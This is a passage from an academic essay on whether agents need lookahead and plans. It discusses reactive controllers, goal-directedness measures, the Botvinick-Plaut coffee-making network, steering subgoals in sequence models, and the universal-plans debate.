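Agre objects that the idea covers too much. Miller, Galanter and Pribram also used "Plan" for a rough sketch with only the major headings filled in, and they applied the word to many aspects of daily life. Agre writes that any phenomenon in human life, looked at in the right way, can count as an instance of Planning. If so, calling a behaviour planned tells us little about what produced it.

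He made a more specific criticism in the panel paper *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990), arguing that the 1960 book treats two accounts of how plans work as one. In the first, the agent retrieves or constructs a whole plan and then executes it. This explains the structure of behaviour but makes the agent almost entirely inflexible. In the second, the agent assembles its plan as it acts, which explains how it adapts but not why its behaviour has structure.

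Agre's point applies to the 1993 criteria because hierarchical description concerns structure and strategy persistence concerns flexibility. In the five-rule car, both arise because the rules respond to each situation, and each response changes the situation so that the next rule applies. The run has phases although the controller is a flat list, so a hierarchical description of the behaviour does not by itself show that the mechanism is hierarchical.

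### The ant and the assassin bug

Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) gives the best-known argument for looking outside the agent to explain its behaviour. Simon pictured an ant walking home across a beach, angling up a small dune and detouring around a pebble. A drawing of its path would look irregular and hard to explain. Simon argued that this complexity comes mostly from the beach and that the ant itself may be quite simple. He suggested that the same might hold for human beings. In the trace above, the wall causes the most plan-like part of the run, steps 4 to 7. Without the wall, the same controller would drive almost straight to the light.

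But the beach explains only the ant's detours, not why it gets home. Two different creatures released at the same spot would leave different tracks, and perhaps only one would get home. Something about the ant, or some signal that reaches it, has to keep it moving in one general direction. In the five-rule car, the goal signal and rule 4 do this together. Simon's argument reduces how much we need to put inside the agent, but it doesn't establish how much is left. Simon did not oppose planning, and with Allen Newell he developed the problem-space method on which early planning programs were built.

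Donald Griffin argued in the opposite direction when he took the assassin bug's termite-fishing as a sign that it might be planning. His argument is strongest as a claim about probability. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

odds of planning after seeing the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour | planning) / P(behaviour | no planning).

A creature without foresight seems unlikely to disguise itself, capture prey and use an empty skin as bait. If so, observing this combination should be strong evidence of foresight.

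Meeden in effect argues that if simple mechanisms can produce elaborate sequences, such sequences aren't so improbable without planning. Her evolved networks are a small example, since they learned to turn and then approach the light with no reward for the intermediate steps. Natural selection also makes such sequences more likely, because it preserves one that catches termites whether or not any bug understands why it works. Watching the normal sequence again would add little evidence, but someone who favours Griffin's view could disrupt it, for instance by taking away the termite skin, and check whether the bug finds another way to catch termites.

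### Plans as programs, plans as communication

In the 1980s, several researchers attacked the idea that plans control actions at all. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, call the orthodox position "plans as programs". In this picture, a clever planner writes a complete procedure and a simple executive carries it out, handing control back when something goes wrong. They give four objections:

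- Constructing such plans is computationally intractable, and the problem gets worse as the description of actions becomes more realistic.
- Other agents and outside events keep changing the world, so the plan stops fitting.
- An executive with no understanding needs every detail spelled out in advance.
- The text of a plan contains names such as A and B, and somebody has to work out which objects in front of the robot they refer to.

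They were no kinder to systems that alternate between planning and execution. Such a system, they wrote, is like a driver who waits for the car to hit something before changing direction. (The 1993 version of carbot, which had only touch sensors to detect walls, did exactly that.)

In their alternative, "plans as communication", a plan resembles directions to a subway station. Someone following the directions has to interpret them, fill in what they leave out and notice when they no longer apply. The agent uses the plan as one resource among others and keeps deciding what to do.

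Their program Pengi, which follows no plans, illustrates the improvising part. It plays Pengo, a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. A visual system picks out things by their role in the game, such as "the bee I am chasing". A central system helps choose the next action using combinational logic, whose output depends only on its present input.

Agre and Chapman deny that Pengi proves sensible behaviour needs no thought about the future. They write that improvisation involves ideas about what might happen, just as planning does, and in a footnote they correct another researcher who had attributed the opposite view to them. One of their examples is a position that "requires looking ahead". No cube is in line with the bee, so the penguin has to kick one cube against another, where it will stop in line with the bee, and then go round and kick it again. A player who works out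 where the cube will stop before kicking it is looking ahead, however simple the circuitry, and so is not even loosely reactive in that position. Agre and Chapman argue against stored programs that dictate actions, but they leave open how much anticipation good improvisation needs.

Lucy Suchman (2012) makes a related case about people in *Plans*, a chapter whose argument goes back to her work of the 1980s. She argues that people can always project an action in advance, or reconstruct it afterwards, in terms of intentions and typical situations, but that these intentions are inherently vague about what to do in a particular situation. She contrasts this with the planning view, according to which plans come before actions and prescribe them at every level of detail.

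Suchman's argument directly challenges the criterion of hierarchical description. If an observer can always reconstruct an action as a plan, being able to do so is not evidence that a plan produced it. But people can reconstruct planned actions in this way too, so the argument removes a reason for believing in a controlling plan without showing that there wasn't one. A vague intention can also have an effect, for example by ruling out most of what a person might otherwise do.

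Alonso Vera and Simon replied to the situated action movement in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), arguing that systems like Pengi were symbolic. They defined a symbol as an internal pattern that stands for something and can affect what the system does. Pengi has such a pattern for the bee it is chasing, and the pattern affects its movements. On this view, the older theory could easily accommodate situated action, and the supposed break between the two was largely a matter of vocabulary.

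This is a fair point against anyone who thinks Pengi has nothing inside it that refers to the world. But Vera and Simon define symbols so broadly that the five-rule controller uses them too, since its front-touch bit stands for an obstacle and makes the car back up. Even if they are right about symbols, a system can use them in this sense without working out consequences before it acts, as the five-rule controller does.

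In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, David Kirsh granted that a creature can do a good deal by responding to what is in front of it, provided its surroundings contain enough cues to determine the right action. He argued that some activities don't meet this condition, such as predicting what another agent will do, taking precautions against a danger one cannot yet sense, or following a recipe for something one has never cooked. In these cases, the present scene is compatible with several courses of action, and the agent needs some representation of what is absent to determine which is right.

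A defender of reactive control can answer that designers, evolution or training may store the right response in advance, and that agents can leave themselves cues in the world, such as a note on the door. Both answers work well for situations that recur, but they are less convincing for a new recipe, where nobody could have stored the response beforehand. Neither carbot nor the five-rule car faced a problem like this, because the brightness at each step indicated which way to go.

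### Persistence as commitment

A car meets the 1993 criterion of persistence if it resumes its course after an interruption. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave persistence a stronger meaning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where a plan is a commitment. Someone who has decided to take the train tomorrow normally stops comparing the train with driving and starts working out how to get to the station. This partial plan leaves details for later, but it excludes conflicting options and resists reconsideration.

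Bratman's best argument starts from the fact that people have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. An agent that constantly reopened every question would get little done, and nobody could rely on it. He argues that a habit of not reconsidering can therefore be reasonable even if it sometimes leads to a worse choice, so long as the agent does reconsider when circumstances change enough. This is his reply to the objection that it is irrational to stick to a plan when a fresh look would favour something else.

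A second lamp would distinguish the five-rule car from an agent committed to reaching the first. Suppose someone switches on a slightly brighter lamp to the car's right when it is halfway to the first. If the right-hand reading exceeds the left by more than 0.15, the car turns at once, because it was never committed to the first lamp. A committed agent would normally carry on, and change course only if the new lamp offered much more or the way to the first had become difficult.

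Commitment also doesn't require lookahead. A controller could store the first lamp's direction and ignore any other lamp until it reaches the first, which would make it loosely reactive. Bratman's notion of commitment is richer, because a commitment also directs further reasoning about means. Still, experiments can test whether a controller resists distraction. The 1993 experiments didn't, because the pen contained only one light.

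### Measuring how well a goal fits

Griffin's argument depends on how much better one explanation predicts behaviour than another, and we can calculate this if both explanations are precise. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) do so in *Agents and Devices* for a triangle moving around a small grid. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its workings, and the intentional stance, in which we predict it by supposing that the system has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them.

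In their formal version, a device is a mapping from inputs and past outputs to the next output. An agent is a goal together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If both kinds of description start with a probability of one half, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the goal-based descriptions jointly give to the observed movements and M_d is the probability that the device descriptions give to them.

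On the grid, the goals are four coloured balloons. A device's next movement depends on the kind of cell in front of it and its last movement. This gives 24 contexts and more than 10^14 deterministic devices. They are all reactive only in the loose sense, because they remember their last movement. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction.

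| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changing balloons midway, if agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| The same movement, if agents cannot switch | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

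For the straight run to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 favours the agent description by about 940 to 1. For the triangle that follows walls, a simple rule about turning at a wall predicts the path far better than a desire to avoid walls does. When the path changes from one balloon to another, it looks like an agent's if the observer allows for changes of mind and like a device's if not, so the result depends on which explanations the observer has included.

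A high score for "agent" is also not evidence of lookahead. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. They call the network entirely reactive, but it plays at a high level even without the program's search, and "it wants to win" is a much simpler description of it than a list of its weights. An observer who makes predictions from the intentional stance has to calculate the best routes to each balloon, but the observed system may have calculated nothing. The five-rule car would probably look like an agent on an open floor, where it heads for the light by a fairly direct route, and like a device in the U-shaped wall, where it repeats the same two moves.

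MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two labels with a quantity. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random. For a policy π and utility function U, their measure is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(d) − log(1/n) ) ],

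where the sum runs over the decisions d, n is the number of options at each decision, and π_β is the policy of an imperfect optimiser of U. The parameter β sets how reliably this optimiser picks the better option. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

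The score depends on the task as well as the policy. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a small grid with a cliff, an optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies could do well by accident. The score depends even more on which variables the observer chooses. Every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the observer allows complicated enough utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment.

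Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this kind that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They argue that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse's path through a small maze, for example, may fit the goal of getting a particular piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or just no longer being hungry. They don't think that looking inside the system solves the problem. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) takes this internal approach. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, it trains classifiers on the activity of networks that had learned from sparse or dense rewards. Somebody must still decide beforehand which examples count as goal-directed.

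Their conclusion seems right for a single path in a single environment. It is less persuasive when an experimenter can change the environment, because some descriptions then fail. *Discovering agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such changes to define an agent, roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A post about the paper, also titled *Discovering Agents*, contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow through a pipe but wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

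Suppose someone crosses the steering wires of the five-rule car, so that a command to turn left turns it right. The controller still sends the command to turn toward the brighter side, so the car veers away from the light and the controller fails to adapt. A copy of carbot's network with frozen weights might well fail too. But if training continued, the punishments would gradually correct the weights, and the network and its training process together would adapt. The test therefore distinguishes a fixed response from a goal that guides learning, but not learning from planning, since model-free training can pass it.

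Recent work on language models faces the same limits. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move one square at a time through grids it could see in full. The model reasons in text before each move, so it isn't strictly reactive, and its text may include lookahead. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

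When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but in 17% it picked up the useless key on the way, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key in 67.3% of runs. The description "it wants to reach the goal square" predicts most of this behaviour, but not the systematic bias towards keys. An observer could explain that bias as a weaker desire for keys or as a habit from training, and these runs fit both explanations. Arghal and colleagues also note that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, so they combined the behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal activity.

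## Does a hierarchical description imply a hierarchical mechanism?

The five-rule car needed no memory, because its inputs at each step were enough to determine the next movement. In many everyday tasks, the current inputs are not enough. A person making coffee may look at a cup of brown liquid, spoon in hand, and be unable to see whether the sugar has already gone in. Because of tasks like this, many psychologists have come to believe that behaviour with a hierarchical description needs a mechanism with the same hierarchy.

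### From chains to schemas

In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley attacked the view that ordered behaviour is a chain in which each action triggers the next. Botvinick and Plaut (2004) restate his argument in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*. The same action can be followed by different ones in different sequences. After stirring coffee, a person might add cream or drink it, so having just stirred does not determine what to do next. Lashley concluded that a person must also have some broader representation of the whole sequence, a schema.

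This is a good argument against simple chains, but it doesn't show what form the schema takes. In most later models, the schema is a tree. In 1972 William Estes proposed a hierarchy of "control elements", each of which activates the elements below it, while inhibition holds back the later ones until their turn. Cooper and Shallice developed the idea furthest in 2000, with a program that makes coffee. Its network has nodes for large parts of the task, smaller parts, and single actions. Active nodes pass activation downwards, competing nodes suppress each other, and goal nodes control how much activation gets through. The program left steps out when Cooper and Shallice weakened the downward flow, and repeated steps when they weakened the competition. People make both kinds of mistake when they are distracted, and much more often after some kinds of brain damage.

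In a model like this, the tree is the mechanism as well as the description. Botvinick and Plaut objected that the programmer usually builds in the nodes, and that a system that had to learn them would need to identify where each subtask begins and ends, which it could hardly do before learning the task. They also objected that the model has no worked-out mechanism for the gates that hold each action back until the earlier ones are complete, although these gates do much of the sequencing.

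Their third complaint concerns a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. With a single node for adding sugar, the model can't vary the amount. With a separate node for each version, it represents nearly identical routines as unrelated.

### A network that makes coffee

Botvinick and Plaut built a simple recurrent network with no schema nodes and no levels. It is reactive only in the loose sense.

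Two of the network's 39 input units give the instruction, coffee or tea. The rest describe the object it is looking at and the object in its hand, by features such as "packet", "torn" or "brown liquid". Its 19 output units stand for actions, of which twelve are mostly manipulations, such as pouring or stirring, and seven direct its gaze to another object. The pouring unit means pouring whatever is in the hand into whatever the network is looking at. A separate program keeps track of the cup, packets and spoon, and works out the next input after every action.

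Between input and output are 50 hidden units. The activity of hidden unit j is

a_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ a_i · w_ij)),

where w_ij is the weight of the connection from unit i, and the sum covers the current inputs and all 50 hidden units as they were one step earlier. This is the network's only memory.

The training set had four versions of making coffee, with sugar or cream first and with sugar from a packet or a bowl, and two versions of making tea. One of the coffee sequences had 37 steps and one of the tea sequences had 20. At each step the network produced an action, and back-propagation adjusted the weights to bring that action closer to the correct one. Botvinick and Plaut also included 267 single-step examples of what is physically possible with the objects, such as putting something down only when the hand isn't empty. The network went through the whole set 20,000 times.

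They then let the network run by itself 300 times, switching on the coffee unit in 100 runs, the tea unit in another 100, and neither in the other 100. It made no errors. Without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. Carbot's goal unit stayed on throughout, but these instruction units were on only for the first step, so after that the network had to keep track of the task itself.

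In one of the coffee sequences, the network receives exactly the same input at four different steps:

| Step | Looking at | Holding | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | cup of brown liquid | spoon | stir |
| 11 | cup of brown liquid | spoon | look at the sugar |
| 21 | cup of brown liquid | spoon | stir |
| 22 | cup of brown liquid | spoon | look at the cream carton |

A strictly reactive controller can't get all of these right, and neither can one that remembers only its last action, since steps 11 and 22 both follow stirring. Either sugar or cream may come next at step 11, but only cream is correct at step 22 because the sugar is already in the cup.

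To see how the network did this, Botvinick and Plaut plotted its hidden states in two dimensions, using a method that preserves the distances between them as closely as possible. Adding sugar from a packet takes the same actions in tea as in coffee, in response to the same inputs. The two series of hidden states trace similar paths, but one is slightly shifted from the other. The similarity lets the network reuse what it has learned about adding sugar, and the shift preserves whether it is making tea or coffee, which it needs to choose what to do after adding the sugar. While the network adds cream, a similar shift records whether it has already added sugar. Information about the whole task, the subtask and the current step is spread across the same 50 hidden units.

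This also solved the waiter's problem. Botvinick and Plaut retrained the network with three new instructions, for no sugar, one spoonful or two. It made all three versions without error, and its hidden states followed similarly shaped paths wherever the versions shared steps.

### Errors under noise

Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to the hidden layer after every action. With a little noise, the network made the kinds of slips absent-minded people make. In 100 runs of coffee-making with a noise variance of 0.10, most errors came at three steps, all transitions between subtasks. When the network erred, it usually carried out a complete subtask at the wrong time, for example by adding sugar again after the cream, or by putting cream in the tea.

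The odds of the cream-in-tea error depended on how often the network had practised each task. They were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two had been equally common, and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common. To explain this, Botvinick and Plaut held the input constant at the end of sugar-adding and gradually moved the hidden state from its usual tea pattern to its usual coffee pattern. As they did so, the output for putting down the spoon fell and the output for looking at the cream carton rose. The more the network had practised coffee, the sooner the cream-carton output overtook the spoon output.

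This intervention shows that the shift in the hidden state affects what the network does, which the plots of carbot's hidden layer do not show.

The noise experiments also produced a prediction about people. During cream-adding, the network's states for "sugar already in" and "sugar not yet in" are most alike in the middle of the subtask and move apart again towards the end. Noise in the middle should therefore make the two easier to confuse, although the mistake appears only at the next transition. When Botvinick and Plaut applied strong noise at a single step, it caused many later errors if the step was in the middle of the subtask and none if it was at the end. Botvinick and Bylsma then interrupted people as they repeatedly made coffee, and they also made more errors after interruptions in the middle of a subtask. This result is evidence that people's memories of context overlap and change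 gradually. It is hard to explain if the errors come only from distraction at the moment of transition.

As the noise increased, the network's behaviour became disorganised gradually, as it does in patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who lose track of everyday tasks after brain damage. Actions that belonged to no completed subtask made up 1% of the total at a noise variance of 0.10, 11% at 0.30 and 58% at 0.50. The mix of errors matched the patients less well. At a variance of 0.20, 77% of the network's errors were omissions, compared with roughly 30% to 40% in studies of patients. But the proportion of omissions rises with severity in patients, reaching a large majority in the worst affected, and the network reproduced this rise, which the 2000 schema model had not.

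### The case for schemas and goals

Cooper and Shallice (2006) replied in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, defending the traditional view that schemas and goals help cause routine behaviour. They described the rival view as treating schemas and goals as by-products of that behaviour.

They objected that the training data already contain the hierarchy. Every sequence the network copied contained whole subtasks in a sensible order, so the network didn't have to discover that adding sugar is a useful unit. This is true, but a child watching a parent make coffee also sees whole subtasks, and the network received no markers of where one subtask ended and the next began. The objection concerns where the structure came from. The network still shows that a learner can acquire it without building a tree of nodes.

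The objection is stronger against the error results, which Cooper and Shallice also disputed. Part of the rise in omissions came from the 267 background examples, in which picking up, putting down and looking elsewhere were acceptable in many situations. When heavy noise made the hidden state unrecognisable, the network tended to produce these actions and omit the specific ones. A different set of examples might have given a different pattern of errors.

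Another objection is that the network has no goals. Botvinick and Plaut argued in 2004 that some of its behaviour looks goal-directed anyway, since it keeps sipping until the cup is empty and treats the sugar packet and bowl as interchangeable. Neither example is strong evidence of a goal, because the training sequences included both sources of sugar and the cup was always empty after two sips. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also criticises the network's lack of goals, adds that the way it learned is implausible, and tries to solve both problems with learning from reward. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, in *The Goal Circuit Model*, hold that the hierarchy in an action sequence reflects the goals and subgoals that the sequence serves.

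Cooper and Shallice want explicit goals mainly because they allow flexibility. Someone who finds the sugar packet empty will look for the bowl, because they want sweet coffee and know another way to get it. The network has learned which actions go with which inputs and contexts, but no training sequence included an empty packet. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures to new circumstances quite readily and something besides the statistics of past sequences influenced their choices. These results count against a network that only reproduces its training sequences, but don't establish that people have one node for each subtask.

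In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied that their critics had mistaken superficial matters of implementation for fundamental matters of theory. This is a fair description of the choice of training examples, which could change without altering the theory. The absence of goals is harder to dismiss as a matter of implementation. In 2004 they had acknowledged that people sometimes use explicit goals, and suggested adding units to represent desired states. They had also written that planning appears to need some way of forecasting the results of actions. With those additions the network might well be flexible, but much of its flexibility would come from goals and forecasts, which the original design lacked.

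Botvinick and Plaut therefore make the stronger case about routine behaviour. Their network performs tasks with several levels, although its design has no corresponding levels and no separate schema nodes. It does need memory, however. Its hidden state carries information about the whole task for many steps, and changing that information changes the action, so the network meets Lashley's requirement for a broader representation of context.

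### Subgoals inside a sequence model

Larger networks allow a more direct search for parts that correspond to phases. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate agents that visit coloured squares in a set order. Autoregressive models, such as language models, predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. These networks predicted the agent's next action from everything it had observed so far, which is a loosely reactive design.

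In one environment, the agent moves one square at a time on a 7×7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. In the other, the agent is a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", and each action sets the torque on eight joints. The demonstrations had no labels for where the agent was heading. The networks also learned to predict the next observation to some extent, which helped them form usable subgoals in the grid world.

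On the grid, a subgoal was a pair of colours to visit in order, and there were four pairs. Kobayashi and colleagues trained probes to identify the agent's current subgoal from the network's activity at a single moment. Guessing evenly among the four subgoals would give 25% accuracy. The probes' accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and rose to about 50% around the middle of the network. The probes also assigned higher probabilities to the correct subgoal as the network processed more of the agent's movements. This result is striking because the network had learned only to predict the next step, but a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

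So they tried steering the network. In networks of this kind, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream. If e is that list at a given layer, they changed it at every step to

e + U_g · e,

where U_g is a matrix of weights that they had trained for subgoal g. They left the original network's weights unchanged. While one matrix was in force, the agent headed for one subgoal, and the network still worked out the individual movements from what it observed. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network.

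They then tested the grid network on courses of six subgoals, twice as long as any in the training data. None of the transitions between subgoals had occurred in training. The network completed these courses with a high success rate when they switched the matrices on in the right order.

### From labelled subgoals to learned ones

In that experiment, people chose the subgoals and decided when to switch. Kobayashi and colleagues next added a second network, a metacontroller, to do both without labels. It turns a short list of numbers, the code z, into a steering matrix, and updates the code at each step t:

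z_t = β_t · z̃_t + (1 − β_t) · z_(t−1).

Here z̃_t is a newly proposed code and β_t is a switch with a value between 0 and 1. The metacontroller keeps the old code when β_t is near 0 and replaces it with the new one when β_t is near 1. It was never given the times at which the agent's subgoal changed. After training, the switch nevertheless stayed close to 0 for long stretches and jumped towards 1 almost exactly when the subgoal changed.

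The codes also affected the ant's behaviour in runs other than those they came from. Kobayashi and colleagues recorded the code that was active when the ant reached a particular colour, then inserted it at step 30 of runs with other layouts. The ant reached that colour in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without the code. For a transition that never occurred in the training data, the success rate rose from 10% to 24%. Most attempts still failed, so the codes are better described as strongly influencing the ant's behaviour than as reliably controlling it.

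These results suggest that a unit is part of the mechanism if changing it changes the agent's behaviour. The tree that Meeden and colleagues drew of carbot's behaviour is a summary, because redrawing it would not move the car. A steering code stays constant while the individual actions change, but replacing it partway through a run changes where the agent tends to go, even in layouts where nobody recorded the code.

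But the switch and the codes belong to the metacontroller, which Kobayashi and colleagues added. During training, the metacontroller had access to the whole sequence, including later steps, so its well-timed switching isn't evidence that the original network could predict the change. A trained steering matrix might also create a tendency to head for blue rather than activate an existing one.

They argue against this last possibility. When they trained the metacontroller and the original network together, instead of freezing the network first, the switch usually fired once at the start and never again. Useful subgoals appeared only when the network had already learned to predict actions, which suggests that this learning had organised its activity by subgoal. A more direct test would be to erase the subgoal information from the unaided network and see whether it still follows its route. Researchers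 have run related tests on plan representations in networks that play Sokoban.

Finally, Kobayashi and colleagues rewarded the system only when it completed the whole course. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that had access to the future with a policy that used only the past, and trained this policy to choose codes. The policy learned to complete the course in most runs. The original network, choosing its own actions, had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing it. Ordinary reward training failed because there was almost no success to reinforce, and the network kept producing the kinds of sequence it had copied.

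This is much like the inflexibility that Cooper and Shallice criticised, and the remedy was a separate, higher-level part that selects subgoals. But the networks had learned the subgoals from unlabelled demonstrations, so nobody had to write a schema for each one.

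## What can a controller without lookahead do, and where does it fail?

The networks that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on demonstrations almost never completed a new, longer course by themselves. They may have failed because they lacked lookahead or because they had stored the wrong responses. In a large class of tasks, a strictly reactive controller with the right response for every situation does as well as the best possible planner. However, it is hard for a controller to acquire and store so many responses, and to recognise which situation it is in.

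### A stored mapping that matches a planner

A Markov decision process models a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. The reward and the probability depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The process is fully observed if the agent's input identifies the state exactly. With discounted reward, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is between 0 and 1.

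The best achievable value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ], where the sum runs over all s′.

An agent acts optimally if it always takes an action that reaches this maximum. The expression in brackets doesn't depend on earlier states, so remembering them can't improve the choice. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that for such processes, some optimal policy is both memoryless and deterministic.

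Suppose a robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns, with walls on three squares and a light in the bottom right corner. It earns 1 for reaching the light and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.9. A square that is d moves from the light has a value of 0.9^(d−1). The arrows show the best move from each square.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.66 → | 0.73 → | 0.81 → | 0.90 ↓ |
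| Row 2 | 0.59 ↑ | wall | wall | 1.00 ↓ |
| Row 3 | 0.53 ↑ | 0.48 ← | wall | light |

On the square marked 0.48, the robot is two squares from the light but eight moves away by the only open route. A controller that steered by brightness would keep driving the robot into the wall. The stored arrow sends the robot left, away from the light, and a planner that simulated every route would choose the same move. Like the five-rule car, the robot can resume its course after an interruption without remembering it.

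A programmer can calculate the table by applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. But each table is correct for only one position of the light, so the robot would need nine tables if the light could be on any of the nine open squares.

### How large does the table have to be?

In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed giving agents a "universal plan", which assigns a primitive action to every possible situation. His example was a blocks world in which a baby knocks blocks over. A fixed list of moves becomes useless as soon as the baby interferes, but a universal plan already has an action for the new arrangement.

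Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, attacked this idea in 1989 with a counting argument. Suppose an agent has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and every combination of readings can occur. It can then face 2^n situations, which is 1,024 for 10 sensors and 1,073,741,824 for 30. With a on/off actuators, there are 2^a possible responses to each situation, and therefore (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans. A circuit of g gates, each with two inputs, can take at most

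16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)

forms, because there are 16 types of gate and each of the 2g + a connections can come from any gate or sensor. Unless there are at least as many circuits as plans, some plans have no circuit. Ginsberg concluded that a typical plan needs a number of gates on the order of 2^n.

For a single actuator, his formula gives about 63 gates with 10 sensors and about 20 million with 30. A modern chip could hold either circuit. But the number of gates nearly doubles with each extra sensor and reaches about 10^16 at 60 sensors, and even a small camera image contains far more than 60 bits.

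Ginsberg's test case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. He also doubted that an agent could ignore most of its sensors. For example, if a baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice depends on where the baby is and even whose baby it is.

He did not object to preparing for all the reasonably likely events, and thought approximate universal plans suitable for tasks such as playing a video game. He also noticed that the same count might seem to make planning impossible, since a planning program runs on a circuit too. He answered with the intuition that people do solve such problems by "figuring out what to do", and that programs could imitate them.

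Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies to arbitrary functions, and that useful functions are not arbitrary. If the count did apply to useful functions, vision would require a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that make a much smaller circuit possible.

As evidence he offered Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can form 45! (about 10^56) configurations. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 gates. The circuit controls a few visual markers that it can place on blocks and move around. To find the stack it should copy, Blockhead puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table and up one block, and then jumps it to the right until nothing is left on that side. It then looks for another block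 with the same label as the marked one, moves any blocks above it to the table one at a time, and puts it in place. Then it moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process. Nothing else in the scene affects the circuit.

Blockhead shows that a huge number of situations doesn't by itself make a task too hard for a controller without lookahead. But it is only loosely reactive, because the positions of its markers serve as a memory of its progress. Chapman made the same point about Pengi, whose visual system also keeps a memory. Blockhead's visual task was also easy, since the system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulator's data. The blocks task is forgiving too, because a block put on the table is still available later, whereas a bad push in Sokoban can be permanent. Chapman himself called Blockhead a trivial system for a trivial problem, and accepted that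 many tasks require people to make and use plans.

Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) describes the dispute as a trade-off between time and space. A cache stores results for reuse, which takes up memory but shortens response time. Schoppers considered both extremes undesirable but defended using more space.

Schoppers (1994) then revised the estimate in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*. Sensor readings are rarely independent, so he started from the number w of world states and found that a plan should grow on average as w / log w. In a blocks world with N blocks, w is roughly N^N, but actual universal plans grew only as N^3. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N^3 is 729, though both expressions describe rates of growth rather than exact sizes.

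Variables made the difference. A rule such as "if any block x is on top of the block you need, put x on the table" replaces a separate rule for each block. For plans with variables, Schoppers estimated a size that grows as

(w / log w)^e, with e = 1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v),

where p is the number of preconditions per action, v is the number of those that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects a variable could stand for. Without variables, e is 1. With p = 3, v = 1 and b = 9, it is about 0.46, so the plan grows slightly more slowly than the square root of w / log w. The agent does have to find a suitable x each time it uses the rule, but this is a search through objects that are already there, not through possible futures.

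### Small and fast at the same time

Blockhead and the blocks-world plans are cases where a large table compresses well. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) showed that such compression is almost certainly not possible for every planning problem.

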